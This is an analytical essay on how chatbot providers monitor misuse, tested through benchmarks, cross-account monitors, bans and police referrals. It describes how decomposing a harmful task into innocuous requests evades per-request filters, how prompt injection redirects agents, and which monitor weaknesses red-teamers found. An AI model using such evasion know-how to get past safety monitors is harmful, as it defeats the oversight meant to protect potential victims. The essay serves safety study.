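Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that OpenAI called the research methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to detect and refuse violent content better. Google said the researchers had tested an older Gemini model. The article does not explain which flaws OpenAI meant, but the test has some clear limits.

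Press reports describe no control conversations, in which the same boy asks for the map or the rifle without having said anything worrying. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot is taking earlier messages into account or refusing every question about guns. For example, My AI told one user that it could not provide information about buying guns, which it might have said to anyone. The reported results also include no honest users, such as a student who discusses school shootings for an essay and then asks for directions to her own school, so a chatbot that refused her too would have scored just as well.

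These limits matter most for the chatbots that did well. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time, so they plainly made little use of the warning signs, and the gap between them and Claude is far too large to be chance. But Claude refused only about ten more times than My AI. Those ten refusals are not independent of one another, because each scenario produced four responses, so the test is weak evidence that Claude refuses more often than My AI.

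Two months after CCDH published its results, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier messages when interpreting a later request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm but by only 16% in cases of harm to others, the subject of the CCDH test.

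### Why a filter on single requests misses a divided task

The supposed teenagers made little effort to hide what they wanted. Other users hide their goal by splitting it into harmless-looking requests, a tactic called decomposition. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used chatbots to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do.

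A filter that checks only the cover-letter request is right to allow it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask for such a letter is a fraudster. The correct probability of harm is then 0.1%, and no amount of training can improve on that estimate, because nothing in the message distinguishes the fraudster from the other 999 people. A threshold low enough to block the fraudster would also block all of them. The same is true of the interview question.

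To measure the problem in more dangerous subjects, Brown, Sabbaghi and their co-workers generated 4,800 candidate questions. They kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and strong models with fewer safeguards agreed on. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions that a program derived from them.

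Filters had similar trouble. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, a filter anyone can download from Meta, on pieces of the forbidden questions and pieces of permitted questions about the same subjects. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful item as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60 on the divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of both, it still detected divided questions less well than jailbreaks, scoring 0.76 and 0.89.

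### Flagging a divided task in time

A monitor can read all the pieces of a harmful task together if they are in one conversation, but a correct flag is of little use once the harm is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors act in time. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which can use tools such as e-mail as well as write. In some, the user splits a harmful task into three to 13 requests. In others, the harmful instruction comes from prompt injection rather than from the user. The rest are harmless or end with the agent refusing.

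In each harmful transcript, the researchers mark a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a deceptive e-mail, and at message 68 it passes on the stolen data. A monitor that flagged message 71 would have correctly identified the conversation as harmful, but too late to stop the data from being passed on.

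An ordinary catch rate hides this difference because it adds up three kinds of flag:

catch rate = flagged early + flagged in time + flagged late

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations: 35% before the window opens, 30% while it is open and 25% after it closes. The monitor would score 90% on most tests, but Pramod and colleagues would count only the 30% flagged while the window is open.

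Researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injection. Yet every monitor was poor at flagging divided tasks inside the window, even though it was typically ten messages long, compared with two for prompt injection.

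The measure may penalize cautious monitors too heavily, since an early flag can still prevent harm. But if the agent had done nothing harmful before the flag, a reviewer has little evidence to justify a block, and an honest user might have triggered the same flag.

The AUC figures probably also overstate how well the monitors work. One AI model played the agent and simulated its tools, so real conversations may be messier. The benchmark measures catch rates while allowing monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, 200 times the 0.05% of live queries that Anthropic's final classifier flagged. A monitor held to a limit near 0.05% would catch less.

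### Notes that carry over to the next conversation

A monitor that reads only one conversation will miss warning signs in others. For example, a man might tell a chatbot on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague, then ask in a new conversation on Thursday when a certain office car park is empty. If the chatbot sees only the second conversation, it has no reason to refuse.

OpenAI's answer, announced in May 2026, is the safety summary, a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then calm the conversation down, refuse to give details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

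With a note about Monday's threat, ChatGPT could treat Thursday's question with more caution without rereading the man's entire chat history. But this only works if the model that writes the notes detects the warning sign. If Monday's message was too vague to prompt a note, Thursday's question will look as innocent as before.

The notes also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so as described in May, they would not help against someone who split a cyberattack across several conversations. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

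### What the reported gains leave out

OpenAI tested the update on simulated high-risk situations in which the danger became clear only over several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

These appear to be relative gains, and OpenAI does not give the rates they started from. The same 52% could describe very different results:

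| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 90% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 60.8% | 60% | 39.2% |
| 65% | 98.8% | 35% | 1.2% |

In the first row, the update leaves most of the problem in place, while in the last it nearly solves it.

The rate of safe responses after the update cannot exceed 100%, so the earlier rate for harm to others was at most 100 / 1.52, or about 66%. Before the update, ChatGPT must therefore have failed to give the intended safe response in at least a third of these cases, and in at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so ChatGPT's failure rate in real conversations may have been much lower.

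OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most notes contain a trivial slip or that a minority are badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1, as many as 16% of the notes could have received the lowest score while the rest were perfect. The difference matters to the user because a note that records "my brother threatened a colleague" as a threat by the user would make ChatGPT treat the wrong person as a possible threat.

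Finally, OpenAI checked whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful preference for answers with or without them. That is reassuring for most users, but a wrong note mainly harms the few people it describes. A novelist who drafts a murderer's monologue one day and asks about rifles the next might get a worse answer because of the notes, and OpenAI has not said how often that happens.

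### A record of each user's most suspicious requests

A provider could also keep the requests themselves. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues compared two ways of doing this for simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 requests.

The simpler method gives a classifier the user's latest requests, fewer than 100 because the classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. It worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful. When most were harmless, the input left out the older harmful ones. For example, if 8 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and evenly spread, the latest 80 will contain only one or two of them.

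The other method scores each request and keeps the 30 that look most harmful, however old they are. All eight harmful requests stay in the record if they score among the user's top 30. A classifier runs on this record whenever the user sends a new request. If it labels the user harmful, the provider denies further requests.

The benefit depended on which model read the record. The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Recognising that several mild requests serve one purpose takes more judgment than scoring them one by one, so today's stronger models may do better. But every classifier in the test raised many more false alarms when harmless requests heavily outnumbered harmful ones, as they would for anyone who also used the chatbot for ordinary work.

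### Comparing requests from different accounts

A record of one user's requests is useful only if the provider knows which requests came from that user. Security Management reports, for example, that the attacker in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, kept using ChatGPT through a second account after OpenAI banned the first.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this problem by comparing the requests instead of identifying the people. Pieces of one task tend to have related meanings, even if they come from different accounts and each looks like routine engineering. The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

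1. **Score it.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and rates how suspicious they look, from 0 to 1.
2. **Place it.** The system converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and finds the group of earlier requests with the most similar average. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
3. **Store it.** The group keeps a list of suspicious excerpts from different accounts, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
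4. **Decide whether to look closer.** The system calls in a second monitor if the request looks fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold.
5. **Judge the excerpts together.** The second monitor, a language model, reads the request alongside the most suspicious related excerpts and decides whether to allow it.

For example, suppose the provider looks more closely at any single request that scores above 0.8, or at any group of similar requests whose four highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.45. No single request passes 0.8, but the four scores add up to 1.8, so the second monitor reads all four. Like a running total of likelihood ratios, the sum lets weak evidence accumulate, but across the group instead of for one user.

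The grouping also makes the method fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 groups, the system makes 1,000 comparisons for each new request instead of 100,000. The system seldom calls the second monitor, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

### How much the monitor catches

The researchers tested the system on 50 simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several accounts, which they hid in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. The table compares their system with an ordinary monitor built on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini:

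| Harmless traffic per unit of attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouped | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit to honest users most clearly. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor refused more than twice as many harmless conversations as the grouped monitor. The grouped monitor also acted sooner. By one measure, it stopped attackers after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that also caught fewer attacks. But 25 steps may be enough to do real damage, so some attacks counted as caught may have partly succeeded.

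The error rates are still far too high for a large chatbot. A rate of 1.47% means 400 wrongful refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million chats, only 1,000 of them harmful, it would mean almost 1.5 million wrongful refusals. Real traffic would also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the grouped monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. For now, the method looks better suited to choosing cases for closer review than to refusing requests automatically.

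Some of the "harmless" and "harmful" labels were also chosen for convenience. The researchers took the attacks from security exercises, many of which students solve for practice, and told the monitor to treat them as forbidden. They do not argue that a real chatbot should refuse such exercises. If 30 students in a course work on the same exercise, they will send related, mildly suspicious requests from 30 accounts, which is the pattern the monitor is meant to detect.

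### What two months of attacks revealed

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, producing more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. Unlike real attackers, they could see the monitor's scores and groups.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. First, pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring groups, none of which accumulated enough evidence to prompt a closer look, so they compared each request with several related groups. Second, ambiguous excerpts stayed in a group too long and raised suspicion of similar later requests from honest users. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious excerpts.

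In testing, the monitor was also unexpectedly useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to develop a jailbreak reuse variants of it even when they change accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead it with false information, and all 29 in which they split a task within a single conversation.

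These results come from an experimental system and from testers working on security exercises, so they do not show how well any provider's monitoring works. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. A provider cannot link separate accounts that have no common trace in their details, timing or content, however much data it stores.

### The privacy cost of remembering more

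People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, family violence and fantasies of revenge, often because they don't want to tell anyone else. A safety summary turns some of these confidences into a record that affects later conversations.

That may be worth it for someone in real danger. But if the system that triggers the notes were as imprecise as the filter in the earlier base-rate example, about 98 of every 100 notes would describe people who were not in danger. For self-harm, this may not matter much, since a gentler answer does little damage to someone who was only sad. A note that someone may be violent is more serious. People who learn that such notes exist may also stop confiding in the chatbot, giving it less chance to direct them to help.

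OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope, kept only for a limited time, and not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. These limits are sensible, but the announcement does not specify how long the notes are kept, who else can read them, or whether users can see, correct or delete them. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, so some will need correcting.

If OpenAI published exactly how long a note lasts, a patient misuser could wait for it to expire. OpenAI could instead let an outside auditor check that period and a sample of the notes.

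Keeping notes for only a short period protects privacy but can miss slow preparation. Before a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025, a 16-year-old reportedly spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. If each note had expired after 30 days, the first warning signs would have been deleted long before the attack. Keeping notes about serious threats for longer would help, but it would also keep notes that wrongly describe someone as a serious threat, which are the most damaging mistakes.

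Both experimental systems keep only the most suspicious requests, which reduces how much text is stored. But this gathers a person's most sensitive messages in one place, where a thief or a curious employee would find them more easily than among thousands of ordinary chats. The provider cannot avoid this by keeping only the embeddings, because the model that makes the final judgment needs the original text.

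When the monitor compares accounts, it may refuse a student's request partly because of what strangers have written. The same request might have been allowed the day before, when fewer people had sent similar ones. If the student appeals, the provider cannot show her all the evidence without revealing other people's conversations.

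## Warnings, suspensions, bans and reports to the police

When evidence against a user builds up, the provider has to decide how to deal with the user as well as the request. Providers tend to start with milder measures and reserve the harshest for strong evidence or grave danger.

### How the penalties escalate

The possible responses, from mildest to harshest, are warning the user in the chat, ending the chat, temporarily suspending the account, banning it, banning the same person's other accounts and reporting the person to the police. Responses become harsher when a user repeats a violation or commits a more serious one. Someone who keeps asking for cruel messages to send a colleague may get several warnings, while one credible threat to kill the colleague could lead straight to a ban and a police report.

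OpenAI lists repeated violations despite warnings among its reasons for deactivating an account. But it says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to assist violence, and aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, if it suspects a violation. It also states that encountering a block, as a virologist might repeatedly do, is not in itself a sign of a violation. Banned people may not return through a new account or a friend's, and the friend may not give them access. For businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole business account, so violations by a few users can lead to a warning for a company that serves thousands.

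Google notifies users when it confirms a violation. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on its AI products or on the user's entire Google account, which for many people holds their e-mail, photos and documents. Google can therefore impose a much heavier penalty than a company whose accounts give access only to a chatbot. This may deter some misuse, but it also does much more harm to users who are restricted by mistake.

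| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder steps | Warnings, ended chats, pauses | Warnings, slower or limited access, suspension | Notices, restrictions on AI products |
| Harshest account penalty | Ban on all the user's accounts | Termination | Restrictions on the whole Google account |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google does not say how many violations count as "repeated". If it published a limit of three, people trying to evade the filters would know they could break the rules twice without losing their accounts. But without a published limit, honest users cannot tell how close they are to losing theirs.

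Penalizing an account cannot retract an answer the chatbot has already given. In GAO's test, for instance, one platform locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

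An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether its user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. It did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time.

The attacker also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after the police had publicly named her. It then shared the account with the police. O'Leary does not explain when the attacker opened the account or what she used it for.

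Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police about the banned account.

### A reporting decision and an undetected account

OpenAI did not report the first account because the people who reviewed it judged that it fell below the threshold for telling the police. It did not act on the second because it did not know the account was hers. With better detection of ban evasion, OpenAI might have closed the second account sooner, but it still would not have told the police unless her chats there met the threshold. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have reported her in June 2025, even if it had never found the second account.

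Nobody can know whether either change would have prevented the attack. A report would have given the police eight months, but they might have found nothing they could act on.

Ban evasion is hard to detect because a provider has to recognise a person from traces such as a phone number, a payment card or a device. Requiring a close match lets through banned users who have a new phone and another card, while accepting a loose match also bans other people, such as a brother who shares a banned user's computer. OpenAI found the second account once it had the user's name, which suggests that the account contained some identifying detail. A search for that detail in June 2025 might have found the account earlier, though a search by name alone would also have turned up innocent people with the same name.

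Hindsight makes it easy to judge the reporting decision unfairly. Suppose reviewers ban 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users later attack someone. If the chats all look alike, a report about any one user has a 0.1% chance of concerning a future attacker. To be sure of reporting all five, the company would have to report the other 4,995 users too. It can do better only if something in the chats sets the five apart. O'Leary's letter does not include the attacker's chats, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether they contained such a sign.

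Several months before O'Leary's letter, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had earlier said publicly that reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. It revised the criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

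That is a useful admission, but the company reached this view after it knew about the attack. A fairer test would be to give her chats to reviewers who had never heard of the case, mixed with similar chats from people who hurt nobody. The new criteria would be an improvement if the reviewers referred her account and few of the others. If they referred most of the accounts, OpenAI would have caught this case only by reporting many harmless people.

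O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds, and better detection of returning users, with priority for the most dangerous. She set no targets for any of this.

### OpenAI's measures of October 2026

On 30 October, OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT tells users about past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists the restricted information: reconstructions of attacks, details of the weapons and how the attackers obtained them, and detailed comparisons of the scale of harm. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available online.

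This policy gives everyone the same limited answer on a whole subject, so an evader gains nothing by posing as a historian. It also withholds information from real historians and from people such as a school official who wants to learn from earlier attacks. The benefit is uncertain where newspapers have already printed the facts, although a chatbot that gathered them into one account would still save an imitator some work.

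ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. It will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account.

Ending a chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing the user's fixation, but it also stops any attempt to calm the user down. Anthropic made the opposite choice for some of these users. Claude can end harmful conversations in extreme cases, but Anthropic has instructed it not to do so when people show signs that they might hurt themselves or cause imminent harm to others, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*. Anthropic's rule seems better for a man who is venting about his boss and might accept help, and OpenAI's for one who returns every night to rehearse the same revenge. Treating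 each man appropriately is difficult because a classifier has to tell them apart.

The limits are tighter for teenagers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will give them less practical information about weapons and about security systems that someone could misuse, even when the question appears harmless. Adults whom OpenAI wrongly treats as minors can prove their age through an outside verification company.

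Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts if it bans their child for violating its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). It is working on similar notices for paused accounts. A parent can look into a weak warning sign with less risk of harm than a police officer can. However, a notice could endanger a teenager who is angry because that parent is violent.

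On 9 December, OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses to address violence. It developed them with Moonshot, an organisation that works against violent extremism.

### Warnings about child abuse material

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November, introduced measures for people who use ChatGPT to look for material that sexualises children. Newsroom America reports that the user sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. After further violations, OpenAI may restrict access for longer, close the account or report the user to the authorities.

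The pause makes repeated attempts much slower. Without it, someone could make 100 attempts in an afternoon, enough for a 63% chance of success in the earlier example. If OpenAI detected every attempt and imposed only a 24-hour pause each time, the same 100 attempts would take over three months. The longer restrictions should end the attempts well before that, unless the user has other accounts.

A wrongly flagged user, such as a social worker asking about a case, can tolerate losing a day. Removing the conversation could be a bigger problem, because she may need its exact wording to explain the mistake.

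### Whether warnings deter people

A warning could work by alerting people who did not realise they were breaking the law, reminding others that someone may be watching, and offering help to those who want to stop. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who has studied whether such messages work.

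Scanlan and his colleagues studied a trial on Pornhub's British site, which showed a warning and a simple chatbot to people whose search terms suggested they wanted abuse images. The warning and the chatbot both directed these people to a confidential helpline. The number of such searches fell during the trial, and most sessions that triggered the warning once did not trigger it again.

These results are encouraging but do not prove that the warning caused the fall. The site showed the warning to everyone who used the listed terms, so there was no comparison group. Many people also stop after a plain refusal. In the invented example of flagged users, 80% of the honest ones gave up without any warning, so if 80% of warned users gave up, that would not show that the warning deterred them.

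A randomised test would give better evidence. A provider could show a plain refusal to a random half of the users it flagged and a warning to the other half. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second tried again within three months, the warning would have cut the share of users who tried again by a third. OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to withhold a safeguard from people looking for abuse material, but it could compare two wordings or introduce the warning in some countries before others.

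Even a good test could count users as deterred when they have only switched to another account, another chatbot or a model on their own computer. The provider can search for linked accounts, but it has no record of what users do elsewhere.

Evidence on warnings shown to people who search for abuse images may not apply to violence either. A warning may stop someone who types a search on impulse, but someone who has spent weeks imagining an attack on his workplace is in a different state of mind, and he might even learn from the warning to keep his plans to himself.

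### Bans, appeals and the missing error rate

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Its reports since 2024 give these figures:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
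| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

It is tempting to read the last column as the share of bans that were mistakes. That would be right only if every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic corrected every mistake. Let *N* be the number of bans, *e* the share that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans, then

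overturned bans = *N* × *e* × *a* × *r*

The published figures give *N* and the number overturned, but not *a* or *r*. Different guesses lead to very different error rates for the first half of 2026:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal (*a*) | Their appeals that succeed (*r*) | Wrongful bans (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 14.7% |

The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of how often bans are wrong, because people who appeal are not typical of those who lose their accounts. A wrongly banned paying subscriber, for example, has a much stronger reason to appeal than a spammer with 500 other accounts.

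Spam also affects the total, because Anthropic forbids automated account creation and one operation can open thousands of accounts. If 10.4 million of the 11.4 million bans fell on such accounts, all correctly, the 42,000 overturned bans would come from the other 1 million. Anthropic would then have reversed 4.2% of its bans on real people, not counting any mistakes it failed to correct.

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. Some overturned bans may be second chances for people who did break the rules. Anthropic also warns of slow replies, so it may decide an appeal in a later period than the user filed it, which could distort the comparison.

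Many bans have nothing to do with dangerous requests, so ban totals are a poor measure of harmful use. Anthropic bans accounts that people create in countries where it does not offer Claude. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in February 2026, users complained of sudden bans after they had used their subscriptions through software other than Anthropic's own. These are the users' own versions of events.

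A provider could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of bans, appealed or not, and having reviewers judge the cases without knowing the original decision. If 30 of 1,000 sampled bans on accounts run by real people were clear mistakes, the error rate for such accounts would be about 3%, plus or minus roughly one percentage point.

### Reports to the police

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported possible violence to the authorities over 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. A rise in referrals could mean more danger, more users or a lower threshold for reporting. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but readers cannot tell how often a referral identifies a real plot without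 knowing the outcomes.

In one of the two cases that OpenAI cited, a referral led to a suspect's detention before any trial. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

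If the allegations are true, the report may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lack evidence that could show whether he was writing a story with the chatbot or whether it had encouraged him. A provider that reports someone should hand over both sides of the relevant conversation.

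Anthropic also reports users to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Florida deputies arrested a woman at home in October after she allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She later mentioned a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), and Anthropic's human reviewers flagged the conversation. A threat that names a target and a weapon is a much clearer case than an account that contains general violent content.

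Other reports had weaker grounds. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude chats, and the company gave the police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Any employer might prefer to be cautious about its employees' safety, but a company that reports doubtful threats against itself should explain whether it would also report doubtful threats against other people.

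Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises Anthropic for having no published threshold for its referrals. Anthropic does have a general exception that lets it disclose user data in an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, but the exception doesn't specify how likely or how soon the harm must be.

Reports about child abuse material are far more common than violence referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. If there are close to 200 violence referrals a quarter, that is more than 300 reports for each referral. OpenAI sends the reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that reviews them and forwards them to the police. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, so the total is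 not a count of offenders. These reports are easier to justify than violence referrals because an abuse image is evidence of a crime, while anyone judging a conversation about violence has to predict what the user will do.

### The case for and against a duty to report

US law reflects this difference. It requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but not to search for it. The duty does not cover threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act permits but does not require the companies it covers to give the authorities a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canada also has a reporting law for child abuse material on internet services, and its main privacy law for businesses has long allowed disclosures in emergencies that threaten someone's life, health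 or security. O'Leary's letter accordingly describes the June 2025 decision as one OpenAI made under its own threshold.

The best argument for a legal duty is that the provider may be the only one who knows about a planned attack, because a user can describe it to a chatbot and to nobody else. The possible victims cannot protect themselves from a threat they have never heard of. Without a duty, their safety depends on which company's chatbot the attacker chose. Therapists in California have had a comparable duty since the 1970s, when the state's supreme court ruled in the Tarasoff case that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

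The comparison is limited because a therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and is professionally trained to assess danger. A reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger, who may be drafting a novel, testing the filter or using somebody else's account. Someone with access to a rival's account could even type threats into it to get the police sent to the rival's home.

A duty to report could also lead companies to report too many users. Under the rule used for filters, a company should report a user when the probability of an attack exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is here the harm of a false report and *H* the harm of a missed attack. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 9, the threshold is 10%. Suppose a law adds a large fine for every missed attack but none for false reports, so that the company acts as if *H* were 99. The threshold falls to 1%, and about 99 of every 100 users reported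 just above it are not dangerous. The police then have to find the urgent cases among these reports.

A report to the police reduces a user's privacy even when the police take no action. Officers may keep a record of the user's angriest messages, and the user may never find out. If the user belongs to a group that the police already treat with suspicion, or lives under a government that punishes dissent, a report could do much more damage than the provider intended.

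People may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts. Someone who is frightened by his own anger might accept a helpline number from a chatbot but say nothing if he expects a police visit. The number of people who would react this way is unknown. People with real plans for violence could switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can report them.

A narrow duty to report would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible and imminent, protect companies that in good faith report a harmless person or fail to report a dangerous one, and require them to publish how many people they report and what the police find. This duty would be close to OpenAI's current rule, with outside scrutiny added. It might not have led to a report in June 2025, when OpenAI's reviewers looked for credible and imminent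 planning and found none. A law meant to catch cases like Tumbler Ridge would need a lower threshold, which would lead to many more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months. It has promised relevant data but, as Rijo notes, has not said which figures it will include. The number of referrals that police judged unfounded would be among the most useful for deciding how low the threshold for referring users to police should be.
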